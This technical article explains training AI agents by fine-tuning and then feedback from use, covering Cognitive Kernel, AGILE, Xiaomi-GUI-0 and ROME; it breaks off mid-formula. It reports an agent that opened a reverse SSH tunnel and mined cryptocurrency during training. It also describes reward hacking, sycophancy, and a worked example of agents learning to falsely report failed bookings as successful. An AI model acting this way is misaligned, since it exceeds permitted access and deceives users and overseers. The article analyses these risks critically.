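# Training AI agents in two stages: supervised learning first, then feedback from use

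## What the two stages are and what counts as feedback

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for someone by taking actions. It might search a database, run a command, fill in a form or ask a question, then use the result to decide what to do next. In most current agents, a large language model chooses the actions. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An action is a sequence of tokens that the surrounding software can carry out.

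Builders can train an agent's underlying model in two stages. Before anyone uses the agent, the model learns to imitate good examples from public datasets and from data the builders collected. Once the agent is in use, the builders update the model based on how its actions turned out and how users responded. The Cognitive Kernel paper describes this scheme for its agent system. Use reveals the agent's own mistakes and the reactions of people who wanted something done, which a fixed dataset lacks. It is less clear whether those reactions are good training data.

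### One booking from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test for customer-service agents, includes the full record of an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o as it books a flight. Another language model played the customer, Mia Li, who wanted to fly economy from New York to Seattle on May 20, as cheaply as possible and not before 11 am. The agent could not see these preferences. It had the airline's written rules and tools, which are functions that read or change the airline's database.

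The customer asks for a flight, and the agent asks for her user ID and the details of the trip. The model then writes a call to a function that looks up her profile. The software runs the function and pastes the result (birth date, payment methods, gold membership) into the text that the model reads next. A search for direct flights returns two, leaving at 1 am and 6 am, and the agent offers both. She says both are too early. A new search finds four routes with one stop. Two of them leave after 11 am, and she chooses the cheaper of those two, at 255 dollars. She wants to pay with two travel certificates. The agent replies that the rules allow only one, proposes using the 250-dollar certificate and charging 5 dollars to her card, and waits for her to agree. The model writes the booking call only after she does. The database returns a reservation number, and the agent confirms the trip in a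 final message.

The *policy model* is the language model that chooses each action based on its input so far. ("Policy" here is the technical word for a rule that maps situations to actions, not the airline's policies.) A *tool result* is the text a function returns. A *trajectory* is the whole record, from the first request through every action and tool result to the last message.

### Supervised fine-tuning

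The first stage is *supervised fine-tuning*. The builders collect trajectories that went well and adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it would have been likelier to write what the agent wrote in them. The quantity to be made small is the loss. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *WebDancer*, who trained an agent to research questions on the web, use in essence this one:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{agent}} \log \pi_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

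Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, $x_i$ is a token, $x_{<i}$ is everything before it, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability the model assigns. A correct next token adds about 0.1 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.9, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. Training is therefore influenced most by the tokens the model was unlikely to produce.

The sum covers only the agent's own $N$ tokens. The customer's messages and the flight list remain as context, but the model is not trained to predict them. Engineers call this masking. One reason for it is that the database supplies the flight list, so the deployed agent never has to write one. A model trained to write flight lists may also make one up when it should wait for the search. Verma's *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failed training runs, has a chapter titled "The Masking Bug That Silently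 Kills SFT" (supervised fine-tuning). *ReToolSQL* (2026), which concerns agents that query databases, adds that a model trained on returned rows would memorise the contents of particular databases instead of learning how to inspect one.

*Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) challenges this convention, though. It compares two versions of each of two small models, fine-tuned on 50,000 trajectories from a computer terminal, one with the usual mask and one with the tool output counted in the loss. Right after fine-tuning, the mask made little difference. On a benchmark of 89 terminal tasks, the smaller model solved 4.5% at the first attempt with the mask and 4.4% without it. After both versions went through the same reinforcement learning, the masked one solved 5.6% and the unmasked one 7.2%. Results for the larger model were mixed, as the masked version stayed ahead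 on single attempts (12.3% against 11.0%) but fell behind when each task got sixteen tries (23.6% against 27.0%).

A model that learns to predict tool output may not be learning what its actions do. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this in related training methods by replacing the true next observation with a mismatched one. Agents still came to solve a wider range of tasks over many attempts, even when the reward carried no information about the environment. Some of the benefit of these methods therefore probably comes from the extra training process itself. Masking tool output is still the usual practice, though the case for it is weaker than it was a year ago.

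### Learning from a reward

Good examples seldom show what to do after a mistake. *Reinforcement learning* uses a number, called the *reward*, instead of an example. The current model attempts the task, something scores the attempt, and an update makes the actions in well-scored attempts more probable and those in badly scored attempts less so. For the Seattle booking, Yao and colleagues set the reward to 1 if the database ends up exactly as it should and the agent's messages contain any information the task requires, and to 0 otherwise.

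The update follows the *policy gradient*, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in this form:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t A_t\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

$J$ is the average reward, which training is supposed to raise, and $\tau$ is a trajectory. The last factor is the change in the weights that would make action $a_t$ more probable in situation $s_t$. The advantage $A_t$ measures how much better things went than expected. It sets how far to move the weights in that direction, or in the opposite direction if it is negative. Suppose the agent tries the same booking eight times and succeeds twice. The average reward is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure one of −0.25. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns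 nothing from the task. Wu and colleagues drop such questions from training.

The probability of a whole trajectory depends on the customer and the database as well as on the model. Their part does not depend on the model's weights, so it drops out of the gradient, and computing the gradient requires no mathematical description of the customer. The mask that fine-tuning adopts by convention therefore follows from the algebra here. A drawback for agents is that many of the simpler methods give every token in a trajectory the same advantage, so a successful Seattle booking would reinforce everything in it, including the opening offer of two flights in the small hours.

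The average in the formula covers trajectories produced by the version of the model being updated, which are called *on-policy*. Trajectories from an older checkpoint (a saved version of the weights), another model or a human clerk are off-policy, and they can push the update in a wrong direction because the current model would have acted differently. A standard remedy weights each action by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. PPO, a widely used algorithm, also clips that ratio to limit how far one batch of data can move the model. Lambert reports that practitioners commonly take one to four update steps per batch before collecting fresh data. Keeping data on-policy is harder for an agent in use, because the conversations come from whichever version the users had, and the builders may be training a later one by the time feedback arrives.

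### Kinds of interaction feedback

*Interaction feedback* is any signal about an agent's action that comes from using the agent. It can come from the user, from the environment (the software and data the agent acts on) or from a *judge model*, a separate language model that scores or filters trajectories. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a system for training agents while people use them, divides feedback by content into evaluative signals, which amount to a score, and directive signals, which indicate what to change.

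| Source | A score | A correction |
|---|---|---|
| User | "That worked", a thumbs-down, or the same request typed again | Both flights are too early; nothing before 11 am |
| Environment | A test passes; a booking call fails | An error message that the payment method is not in the customer's profile |
| Judge model | A vote of +1, 0 or −1 on the agent's last action | A short hint: ask about departure times before searching |

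Nearly every reaction can be turned into a score, but a score carries little information. A −1 on the first flight offer doesn't show whether the problem was the times, the price or the tone. A correction contains much more information but is less common, because a reaction like "thanks, looks good" doesn't include one.

A score serves as the reward in the policy gradient. To train on a correction, Wang and colleagues have the judge model condense the user's reply into a hint, then add the hint to the prompt and run the same policy model again. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to the tokens of its answer. Training then moves the model towards those probabilities when the hint is absent, so that next time it might ask about departure times without being told to.

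In this arrangement, a judge model assigns the reward based on the user's reply. It evaluates the reply several times, and the majority vote becomes the numerical reward. If the judge model classifies a sarcastic "great, thanks" as sincere, the reply is treated as praise in training.

### Neighbouring methods

Many published agents are trained in two stages, but their second stage doesn't use feedback from users. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned their web agent, then trained it with on-policy reinforcement learning on questions they had generated themselves, with a judge model comparing each answer to a reference. Feng, He and colleagues (2024), in *AGILE*, did much the same for an agent that answers shopping questions, and reinforcement learning added 2.3% to the total score that imitation had reached. Builders can run this kind of training before release, as often as they like, but it provides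 no information about whatever the simulated task leaves out.

Human feedback can also come from paid annotators. In the classic recipe, as Lambert describes it, annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. It scores each answer, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that a person would choose one over the other. The policy model is then trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Unlike these annotators, users have a stake in the result, but they are also busier, less careful and under no obligation to respond.

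The third related method is memory, where an agent stores a note such as "Mia Li does not fly before 11 am" in a file and reads it before her next booking. Feng and colleagues' agent keeps experts' advice this way, and *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes in-context reinforcement learning, in which a growing history guides the model's behaviour while its weights stay fixed. Someone can inspect a memory entry and delete it, but a change to the weights isn't stored in one place like this, and it affects everyone who uses that version of the model.

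In practice, the boundary between the two stages is not sharp. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent trained to operate real phones with live commercial apps, partly on requests from real users. When the agent fails, paid annotators replay the trajectory, mark the step that went wrong and supply the right action, which is then used for further training. This is feedback on the agent's own behaviour under nearly real conditions, but it comes from annotators rather than the people who wanted the tasks done. The second stage also does not require reinforcement learning. In *filtered imitation*, builders sample trajectories from the current model, keep those that a judge model or a test marks as successful, and fine-tune on them. This is mathematically close to the policy gradient. If kept trajectories get a reward of 1, discarded ones get 0, and no average reward is subtracted,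 the two updates point in the same direction.

### What the reward leaves out

Each of these signals is a proxy for whether the user got what they needed. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe it as exploiting shortcuts that the reward accidentally allows. It can happen without intent if the score differs from the goal and the agent gets enough training to find the difference. Verma mentions a run in which the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their own scoring can give full marks to an agent that breaks the rules by changing an order without asking the customer first.

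When a person gives the score, reward hacking can take the form of *feedback gaming*, in which the model gets good ratings by deceiving, flattering or manipulating that person. For example, an agent whose booking call failed could tell the user that her seat is reserved and get a thumbs-up days before she reaches the airport and learns otherwise. *Sycophancy* is agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or of their interests, as when a customer wrongly insists that two certificates are fine and the agent tells her she is right. A model may be sycophantic for other reasons, such as the examples it imitated, but ratings that favour agreement will make it more so.

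A score and a user's verdict can differ widely. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people take the customer's part in 165 τ-bench tasks. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be failures or only partial successes. The exact figures deserve some caution, because the participants were playing a role and later audits found faults in some of the tasks and rewards. The disagreement also doesn't show which judgment was right. The automatic check accepts only one final state of the database and can reject a good alternative, while a satisfied customer may not know that the agent booked the wrong day. Training on either signal also trains the agent on that signal's errors, and a rising score doesn't reveal them. The evidence on the second stage therefore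 has to establish whether training on use makes an agent better at what users need or only at what is measured.

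## Builders' reports: Cognitive Kernel and later agents

Tencent AI Lab published the two-stage scheme in September 2024 as part of an open-source agent system. In *Cognitive Kernel*, Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to build an "autopilot", which would write and send an invitation email, rather than a "copilot", which would only draft it. An autopilot has to find any information it needs that the user hasn't given. Most agent systems at the time gave the model a description of the situation and a list of permitted actions at every step. In Cognitive Kernel, the model writes Python code to open files, search past conversations or start a web browser, and it decides when it has enough information to answer. In the browser, it reads a text outline of the page and can click, type, scroll, go back, restart or stop. If an action fails, the software adds the error message to the model's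 input.

The team trained its own model partly because of this design. Prompts in the system often leave out information that the model is supposed to fetch. Commercial models had mostly learned from complete prompts, and they did poorly with these. The team also had no access to their weights, so it could not improve the models through use. Zhang and colleagues started instead from the 8-billion-weight and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, Meta's open model.

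### The original two stages

The first stage was ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The data combined public instruction-following examples, examples of function calls, agent trajectories that other groups released, and a small set that annotators wrote for this system. Afterwards the model could use the system's basic actions, but Zhang and colleagues describe its output distribution as still "relatively flat". The model spread its probability over many possible next actions, so the same request could succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. The problem was worst for requests unlike the training data.

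The second stage was meant to fix this. The team put the first-stage model online and collected its trajectories on requests from public datasets and internal users. Judgments of whether a trajectory succeeded came from users, from the system itself when code produced an error, or from an outside model such as GPT-4. The team then used filtered imitation, training the model only on the trajectories judged successful. If the judgments are right, this is a sensible remedy for a flat distribution, because it concentrates probability on the actions in those trajectories.

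The three judges catch different mistakes. Error messages identify programs that crash, but not programs that run and open the wrong page. GPT-4 can detect the wrong page from the trajectory, but may be unable to determine which of two acceptable pages the user had in mind. The user knows which page they wanted, but may not know whether the answer on it is correct. The paper doesn't report how many trajectories each judge rejected or how often the judges disagreed.

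Users could also correct the agent directly. Switching on an annotation mode added an "Annotate" button beside each turn of the conversation, which opened the full prompt, including the normally hidden system instructions. Users could then rewrite the agent's response and submit it to a database, or leave a suggestion. An edited response can serve directly as a training example, but the user must be willing to read a long technical prompt and able to write a better action than the model's. It is reasonable to ask this of colleagues, but few members of the public would do it.

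The training data consisted of 33,882 instruction-following examples and 49,996 samples of agent data, 83,878 in all. The paper doesn't divide these totals by stage, so it is unclear how much of the training came from use. The team acknowledges that the agent tends to mimic its training trajectories, and that improving it further still depends on feedback from users or outside models. Zhang and colleagues hoped that a later version would learn to judge its own work.

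### Better results, but from which stage?

In their main comparison, Zhang and colleagues run the same system with two models, the trained Llama 3 and GPT-4o, which was the stronger model overall. The table also includes GPT-4o's results on ChatGPT's website, where the model ran within OpenAI's software.

| Test | Trained model in Cognitive Kernel | GPT-4o in Cognitive Kernel | GPT-4o on ChatGPT's website | Grading |
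|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web tasks | 49.0% | 39.4% | 33.7% | By hand |
| Questions about documents | 68.2% | 37.2% | 63.1% | By GPT-4o, against reference answers |
| Memory of past conversations | 85.9% | 59.0% | 59.3% | By hand |

The web test had 104 tasks on live websites. The test's own automatic scoring checks whether an agent passes certain points on one recorded path to the goal. The Tencent team found that this penalised agents for taking other valid paths, so they judged whole tasks themselves. For a purchase, the agent had to put the right gift card in the cart and enter the (fictitious) customer's details in the right fields. The trained model's lead of 9.6 percentage points amounts to ten tasks, and on a test of this size some of that could be luck.

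The document test was much larger, with 1,102 questions about 229 documents, and the trained model's 31-point lead over GPT-4o is too big to be luck. But GPT-4o answered 63.1% of the same questions correctly on ChatGPT's website, the setting OpenAI had built for it, so its 37.2% inside Cognitive Kernel mostly reflects a poor match between the model and the system's instructions. The trained model beat GPT-4o's website score by about five points. Kimi, a commercial assistant from China, did better than both with 70.9%.

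The team built its own memory test. Each case is a conversation followed by a question, in a new session, about something the user said earlier. The team wrote some cases by hand and generated others with GPT-4o, then checked the latter. The reported percentages imply about 30 hand-written cases and 116 generated ones, and the overall score gives the two sets equal weight. If every case counts equally instead, the trained model scores about 82% and GPT-4o about 60%, and the lead shrinks from 27 points to 21. GPT-4o did better on questions about which of two events came first, answering 54.2% correctly compared with the trained model's 45.8%.

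Even with these reservations, the results show that adapting a model to its system matters, since a weaker model trained for Cognitive Kernel beat a stronger one that had only received instructions. The memory result doesn't support Zhang and colleagues' further conclusion that a continuously evolving system is crucial in real applications. That experiment compares a trained model with an untrained one, and the improvement could have come entirely from the first stage, which already included examples made for this system. To isolate the second stage, the team needed to run the first-stage model on the same tests, and the paper has no such score. The users were also internal, so the results are only weak evidence about feedback from the public, which companies such as Cursor, the maker of a code editor, now use to update their models.

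### Before and after reinforcement learning

The experiments by Feng and colleagues do contain the missing comparison, though for a different kind of second stage. Their agent, AGILE, answers questions and can ask a human expert for help at a cost. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and asking the expert subtracts a fixed amount $c$. The average score is therefore

$$\text{score} = \text{accuracy} - c \times \text{share of questions on which the agent asks}.$$

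The team set $c$ to 0.3 for shopping questions and for questions that require combining several Wikipedia articles, and to 0.4 for medical exam questions. The "expert" was the dataset's reference answer, so the agent always got the right answer when it asked.

In principle, reinforcement learning suits this problem better than imitation. Whether the agent should ask depends on whether it would have got the answer right alone, and a person writing example trajectories can't easily know that. With a reward, the model can learn this from its own successes and failures. The table compares the agent after imitation with the same agent after further training with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO.

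| Test | Accuracy | Share of questions on which it asked | Score | Relative gain in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 84.3% → 85.4% | 25.6% → 23.3% | 0.766 → 0.784 | 2.3% |
| Medical exams | 83.7% → 85.2% | 32.2% → 31.6% | 0.708 → 0.726 | 2.5% |
| Wikipedia | 66.8% → 67.5% | 17.1% → 15.6% | 0.617 → 0.628 | 1.8% |

On all three tests, the agent became slightly more accurate while asking for help less often. On the shopping test, which used product categories absent from training, its accuracy on the questions it answered alone rose from about 79% to 81%. On the medical questions, the second stage moved the agent from just behind GPT-4 running in the same system, which scored 0.721, to just ahead of it.

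Still, these gains are small compared with those from imitation. The untrained model, guided only by a prompt in the same system, scored between 0.12 and 0.24 on the shopping test, depending on whether it gave short or long answers. Imitation raised that to 0.766. Removing the agent's memory lowered its final score by 4.0%, and removing its tools lowered it by 9.3%, so both contributed more than reinforcement learning did. It is also unclear whether more imitation would have helped as much, since the PPO version had more training.

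AGILE is therefore evidence that a second stage can improve an agent when the reward is reliable, in this case an exact match with a reference answer. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the reward comes from a user who may be mistaken or may never respond.

### Learning from failed attempts

Cognitive Kernel's second stage discarded failed attempts. Successful examples seldom show how to recover from a mistake, so this stage did little to teach the recovery skills that imitation leaves out.

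More recent builders try to use the failures. The phone agent in the *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (June 2026) learns from failed attempts found in production logs, automated internal tests and limited trial releases. The team removes names, phone numbers and other private details from the logs before annotators replay them. Annotators correct only the first important error in each attempt. Suppose the agent is shopping for earphones and taps an advertisement instead of the search result. It may then compare prices, read reviews and fill the cart competently, but for the wrong product. Correcting the tap addresses the cause, so correcting the later steps too would add work and mostly repeat the same lesson.

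The team also keeps the wrong tap in the history, and recovery examples continue from there. These examples teach the model how to get back from the wrong product page, which an ordinary demonstration would never visit.

Human correction is slow, so a second model, the teacher, does some of the correcting. It scores each step as the agent attempts a task. If the scores stay low for several steps in a row, the teacher takes control for a limited number of steps, puts the agent back on a workable path and returns control. The resulting record contains the mistake, an explanation of it and a recovery. Because the mistakes come from the current version of the agent, easy ones disappear as it improves and harder ones make up more of the new data.

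The team then adds the corrected steps to the supervised fine-tuning data, so what it learns from use becomes part of the first stage of training for a later version. Two rounds of reinforcement learning follow. The first scores single responses through a series of checks, starting with ones that take little compute, such as whether the software can read the action. An unreadable response gets −1, one that fails a later check gets −0.5, and one that passes them all gets 1. In the second round, the agent carries out whole tasks on physical phones and hundreds of simulated ones, and the reward depends on the complete attempt.

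The finished agent completed 72.0% of the tasks on RealMobile, a test the team built from real user traffic, with 100 tasks in live apps on physical phones. It completed 78.9% on AndroidWorld, a public test that runs on simulated phones. The best previous open model of the same size, UI-Venus-1.5, completed 77.6% on AndroidWorld but only 21.0% on RealMobile. Agents that perform almost equally well in simulation can therefore differ widely on real phones, where they encounter login screens, pop-ups and payment checks. This supports the team's decision to train under real conditions. But part of the gap may come from the agent's familiarity with this kind of task, because the team designed both the training data and the test around the behaviour of its own users.

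As with Cognitive Kernel, the main results don't show how much each stage contributed. They include no score for the starting model, Qwen3-VL, for the agent after fine-tuning alone, or for a version trained without the corrected errors. The first stage was also very large, with about 1.2 million steps from 120,000 trajectories. A stronger commercial agent had produced many of these, and imitating it could account for much of the improvement. The agent did worst on a group of 16 tasks that test whether it refuses risky requests, such as deleting an account, and notices impossible ones, such as finding a series with a perfect rating when none exists. It handled 43.8% of these correctly, compared with 62.5% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The corrections were supposed to teach the agent to recognise when something has gone wrong, so a score without them would be particularly useful here.

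*Let It Flow* (2025) describes another way to keep failures in the data, used to train ROME, Alibaba's open model for programming and other work in a computer terminal. During supervised fine-tuning, the team masks any turn with a failed tool call, so the call stays in the context but the model isn't trained to produce it. Xiaomi's team does the same with repeated actions. If an agent taps a frozen button four times before going back, the taps stay in the history, but the model is trained only on the step back.

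### What belongs in the first stage

The second stage can only reinforce or correct what the model already does at least occasionally, so the choice of first-stage examples matters for both. *Let It Flow* reports five findings from experiments in which ROME's builders varied the mixture of data:

- Examples with long, repetitive or contradictory reasoning made the agent less efficient and worse at using tools.
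- Good programming examples, especially in Python, improved performance in other domains as well.
- Reasoning examples without any tool use tended to make the agent call tools repeatedly for no reason.
- A noticeable share of expert demonstrations passed their tests but contained errors.
- Examples in several languages did no harm to tool use.

The third finding is perhaps the least expected, because an agent with more practice at reasoning might be expected to need its tools less. This is a guess, but the reasoning examples may never show a tool result settling a question, so the model doesn't learn when to stop checking. The findings come without figures, so we can't tell how large the effects were or whether they would hold for a different model.

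The fourth finding applies well beyond ROME. If a program passes its tests for the wrong reason, a model that imitates it learns the same flaw, and a filter that relies on those tests will miss the flaw again in the second stage. ROME's builders responded with several checks. Simple rules remove malformed tool calls, a language model judges whether the solution addresses the original problem, the software runs the solution, and human experts inspect a sample. Xiaomi's team checks its machine-generated trajectories by dividing each task into parts and having a judge model verify every part. On 320 trajectories, the judge's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 94% of the time. That is a good rate for an automatic judge, but it would still produce thousands of wrong verdicts across 100,000 trajectories.

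ROME's builders chose a final mixture of 70% agent tasks, 15% reasoning problems and 15% general instructions, with about a million examples in total. A second, smaller round of fine-tuning used only trajectories that had passed stricter checks. Agent data made up about 60% of Cognitive Kernel's samples, but that figure covers both of its training stages. Xiaomi's largest component was 4.4 million examples in which the model identifies the buttons, text and other elements on a screen. The right mixture appears to depend on what the starting model lacks. For example, a phone agent must be able to find a button in a picture, which a programming agent that reads text doesn't need to do.

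### Reinforcement learning in ROME, and an unexpected side effect

ROME's second stage used programming tasks with automatic tests. The agent received a positive reward only if its solution passed every test, and it could not see the test files while it worked. The team kept roughly 2,000 tasks of moderate difficulty from about 60,000 candidates, leaving out those the model would always or never solve.

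Instead of giving every token in a trajectory the same credit, ROME's builders divide the trajectory into chunks, each of which normally ends with a tool call. The credit for chunk $k$ is

$$G_k = \gamma^{\Delta_k} R,$$

where $R$ is the final reward, $\Delta_k$ is the number of chunks between this one and the end, and $\gamma$ is a number no greater than 1. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, for example, an action ten chunks before the end receives about 60% of the credit that the last one does. Early fumbling in a successful attempt is therefore reinforced less. The rule is crude, though, since an early action can also be the one that made success possible.

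*Let It Flow* describes a way to train an agent on tasks it almost never solves. The agent starts partway through an expert's successful trajectory and at first only has to complete the last step. Once it can do that, training moves the starting point further back, until the agent can do the whole task. This worked on one difficult task where every ordinary attempt from the beginning had failed. A faster version, which starts attempts from several points at once, also raised average success on a small set of tasks. Both experiments compare two reinforcement learning methods, so they support the technique but don't measure how much the second stage as a whole added to fine-tuning. The final model solved 57.4% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a test based on real software bugs, and 24.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0.

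During this work, the agent also did things that nobody had asked for and that its tasks didn't require. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported that the training servers were trying to reach internal network resources and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations kept recurring at times when the agent was running code. The team then found in the logs that the agent had issued the commands. In one case it had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside computer get in past the firewall. It had also used some of the graphics processors meant for training to mine cryptocurrency.

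The logs are good evidence that the agent did this, but much weaker evidence of why. ROME's builders attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, as a side effect of letting the model use tools freely while optimising for success. That is plausible, but they don't report how often the model behaved this way before reinforcement learning, and earlier training could have contributed. A reward based only on tests does nothing to discourage the behaviour, because an attempt that passes every test while mining cryptocurrency gets the same reward as one that only passes the tests.

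The team responded by creating tasks with hidden hazards, such as a code-editing job in which changing a protected system file looks like a shortcut. It paired these tasks with trajectories that complete the work safely, for use in both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The team saw the need for these examples only because a firewall, which had no part in the training, was monitoring the agent's actions.

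## Theory: why the same loop can improve or corrupt an agent

The builders' experiments don't explain why training an agent on its own attempts should help at all, or when it will make the agent worse. Theoretical work partly answers both questions.

### Why imitation may not be enough

A model that learns from an expert's trajectories sees only the situations the expert got into. After a mistake it may land in a situation that no example covers, where it is likelier to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe how bad this can get. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In situations the expert visits, the model departs from the expert's action with probability $\epsilon$. The model's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ then satisfies

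$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon,$$

where $\pi^*$ is the expert. The square arises because a first mistake can happen at any of $T$ steps and can spoil up to $T$ steps after it.

This is a worst case, but some problems come close to it. In one example, a model writes a sequence in which each item depends on the one before, and it errs 1% of the time when the previous item is correct. By Ross and colleagues' formula, it makes about 1.9 mistakes on average in 20 steps and 6.4 in 40. If mistakes didn't lead to further mistakes, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4.

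Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert demonstrates the task, and the model learns from the demonstrations. Then the model attempts the task itself, and the expert writes down the right action for every situation it reached. The builders add these labels to the dataset, train a new model on everything collected so far, and repeat. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting models satisfies

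$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1).$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, and $O(1)$ is a term that doesn't grow with the length of the task. The number $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. An agent that offers a 1 am flight loses only a step or two, so $u$ is small. Buying a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day can ruin the whole task, so $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears.

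DAgger also needs an expert to label whatever situations the model gets into. Xiaomi's annotators do something similar when they correct the first important error in a failed attempt, but ordinary users mostly don't. A thumbs-down is valuable because it comes from a situation the agent actually reached, though it doesn't include the action an expert would have taken. Filtered imitation therefore trains on the agent's own situations, as DAgger does, but it copies the agent's actions instead of an expert's.

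*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later weakened the case against plain imitation by revisiting the $T^2$ bound with the logarithmic loss, which supervised fine-tuning uses. Longer demonstrations contain more to learn from, and this can offset the extra opportunities for error. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the model can represent the expert's policy, and one set of weights serves every step, then the performance gap between the model and the expert grows only in proportion to the length of the task. Without further assumptions, querying the expert during training brings no improvement. In tests on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, imitation got no worse as tasks got longer, once the rewards were adjusted for length.

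Language models meet the condition about weights, but human experts are seldom so consistent. Foster and colleagues show that when the expert varies, quadratic growth can return unless the task meets a condition similar to a small $u$. They also think that interactive training probably does help in practice, and that the usual theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain why. Compounding errors are therefore a good reason to try a second stage on long tasks, but they don't guarantee that it will help.

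### Should a deployed agent keep learning?

Even an agent that imitates perfectly can do worse when the world changes. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position* that a deployed agent should never stop learning if it still receives a reward and cannot reach the best possible policy. They identify four sources of change: the agent's own actions alter its environment, the environment changes by itself, the people in charge revise the goals, and situations come up that training never included. A checkers program that has solved the game can safely stop learning, but an airline agent could meet all four kinds of change within a year.

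In 2021, for example, Lyft began using real-time outcomes to update its system for matching drivers with riders. Each match moves a driver across the city, which changes which matches are possible next. Lyft's team tested the system by alternating between policies in live operation and reported over $30 million a year in additional revenue.

Builders can test a fixed policy thoroughly before release, but one that keeps changing may go wrong afterwards. Behdin and colleagues argue that a fixed policy also becomes unsafe as its environment changes, or else depends on people to notice and retrain it. They recommend continual validation and a fallback policy. They also prefer that the agent decide when to update. This preference is harder to accept, because requiring human approval gives builders a chance to inspect a checkpoint before anyone uses it.

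Their argument applies only where a reward signal "exists and can be trusted". They count click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions as reliable feedback, but all three are only proxies for what users need. How much this matters depends on how training uses the signal, and a short calculation shows the effect for filtered imitation.

### What filtering on approval does

Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the current model responds to a situation with behaviour $y$, and $a(y)$ the probability that $y$ wins approval. If the builders sample many attempts, a share $\pi(y)\,a(y)$ of them will both show behaviour $y$ and pass the filter. Fine-tuning teaches the model to imitate the attempts that passed. An ideal update reproduces their proportions exactly:

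$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) = \frac{\pi(y)\,a(y)}{\sum_z \pi(z)\,a(z)}$$

The denominator is the overall approval rate. It cancels when we compare two behaviours, so each round multiplies the odds of one against the other by the ratio of their approval rates. Truth and usefulness change these odds only if they affect approval.

Suppose a booking call fails. The agent sees the error message, but 10% of the time it tells the user that the booking succeeded. Users can't see the error. They approve 80% of these false reports and only 20% of the honest ones, because they dislike hearing that a booking failed. Out of 1,000 failed bookings, 100 end in a false report and 900 in an honest one. Users approve 80 of the false reports and 180 of the honest ones. These 260 approved reports become the training examples, so 31% of them are false. The odds of a false report have quadrupled from 1:9 to 4:9. After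 two more rounds, the agent falsely reports success for 88% of failed bookings.

The approval rate on failed bookings rises from 26% to 38%, then 58%, then 73%. Anyone who judged the agent by its ratings would think it was steadily improving.

Now suppose the builders add a judge model that removes a share $c$ of the false reports before training. Each round then multiplies the odds by $4(1-c)$.

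| False reports the judge removes | Factor per round | Share of false reports at the start and after rounds 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 10%, 31%, 64%, 88% |
| 50% | 2 | 10%, 18%, 31%, 47% |
| 75% | 1 | 10%, 10%, 10%, 10% |
| 90% | 0.4 | 10%, 4.3%, 1.7%, 0.7% |

The judge must catch more than 75% of false reports to reverse the trend, or more than 77.5% if it also removes 10% of the honest ones. A judge that compares the agent's message with the tool result should manage this easily, but one that reads only the user's reply will miss any false report the user didn't notice. High overall accuracy doesn't show that a judge catches enough false reports. If one booking in twenty fails, false reports are 0.5% of all the agent's responses, so a judge that misses every one of them can still be right 99.5% of the time.

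The same arithmetic can improve an agent. Suppose that in 10% of conversations the agent asks about departure times before it searches. Users approve 80% of those conversations and 20% of the rest, in which it offers flights at 1 am. The useful habit then spreads at the same pace, from 10% to 31%, 64% and 88%. Here approval tracks success because users can see whether the flights suit them.

The calculation simplifies real updates by assuming plenty of data, a model that can match any proportions, and approval rates that stay the same. In practice, users who have been stranded at an airport will probably become more suspicious, and training on other tasks may make the agent more or less honest. Still, an agent trained with simulated users did learn to lie about bookings, which is the direction the calculation predicts.

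### How much error the signal can contain

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, find a similar threshold for reinforcement learning. They analyse GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Suppose the checker accepts good answers at a rate TPR and bad ones at a rate FPR, and let $J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$ (no longer the total cost). If $p$ is the probability of a bad answer, it changes over time as

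$$\dot p = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2,$$
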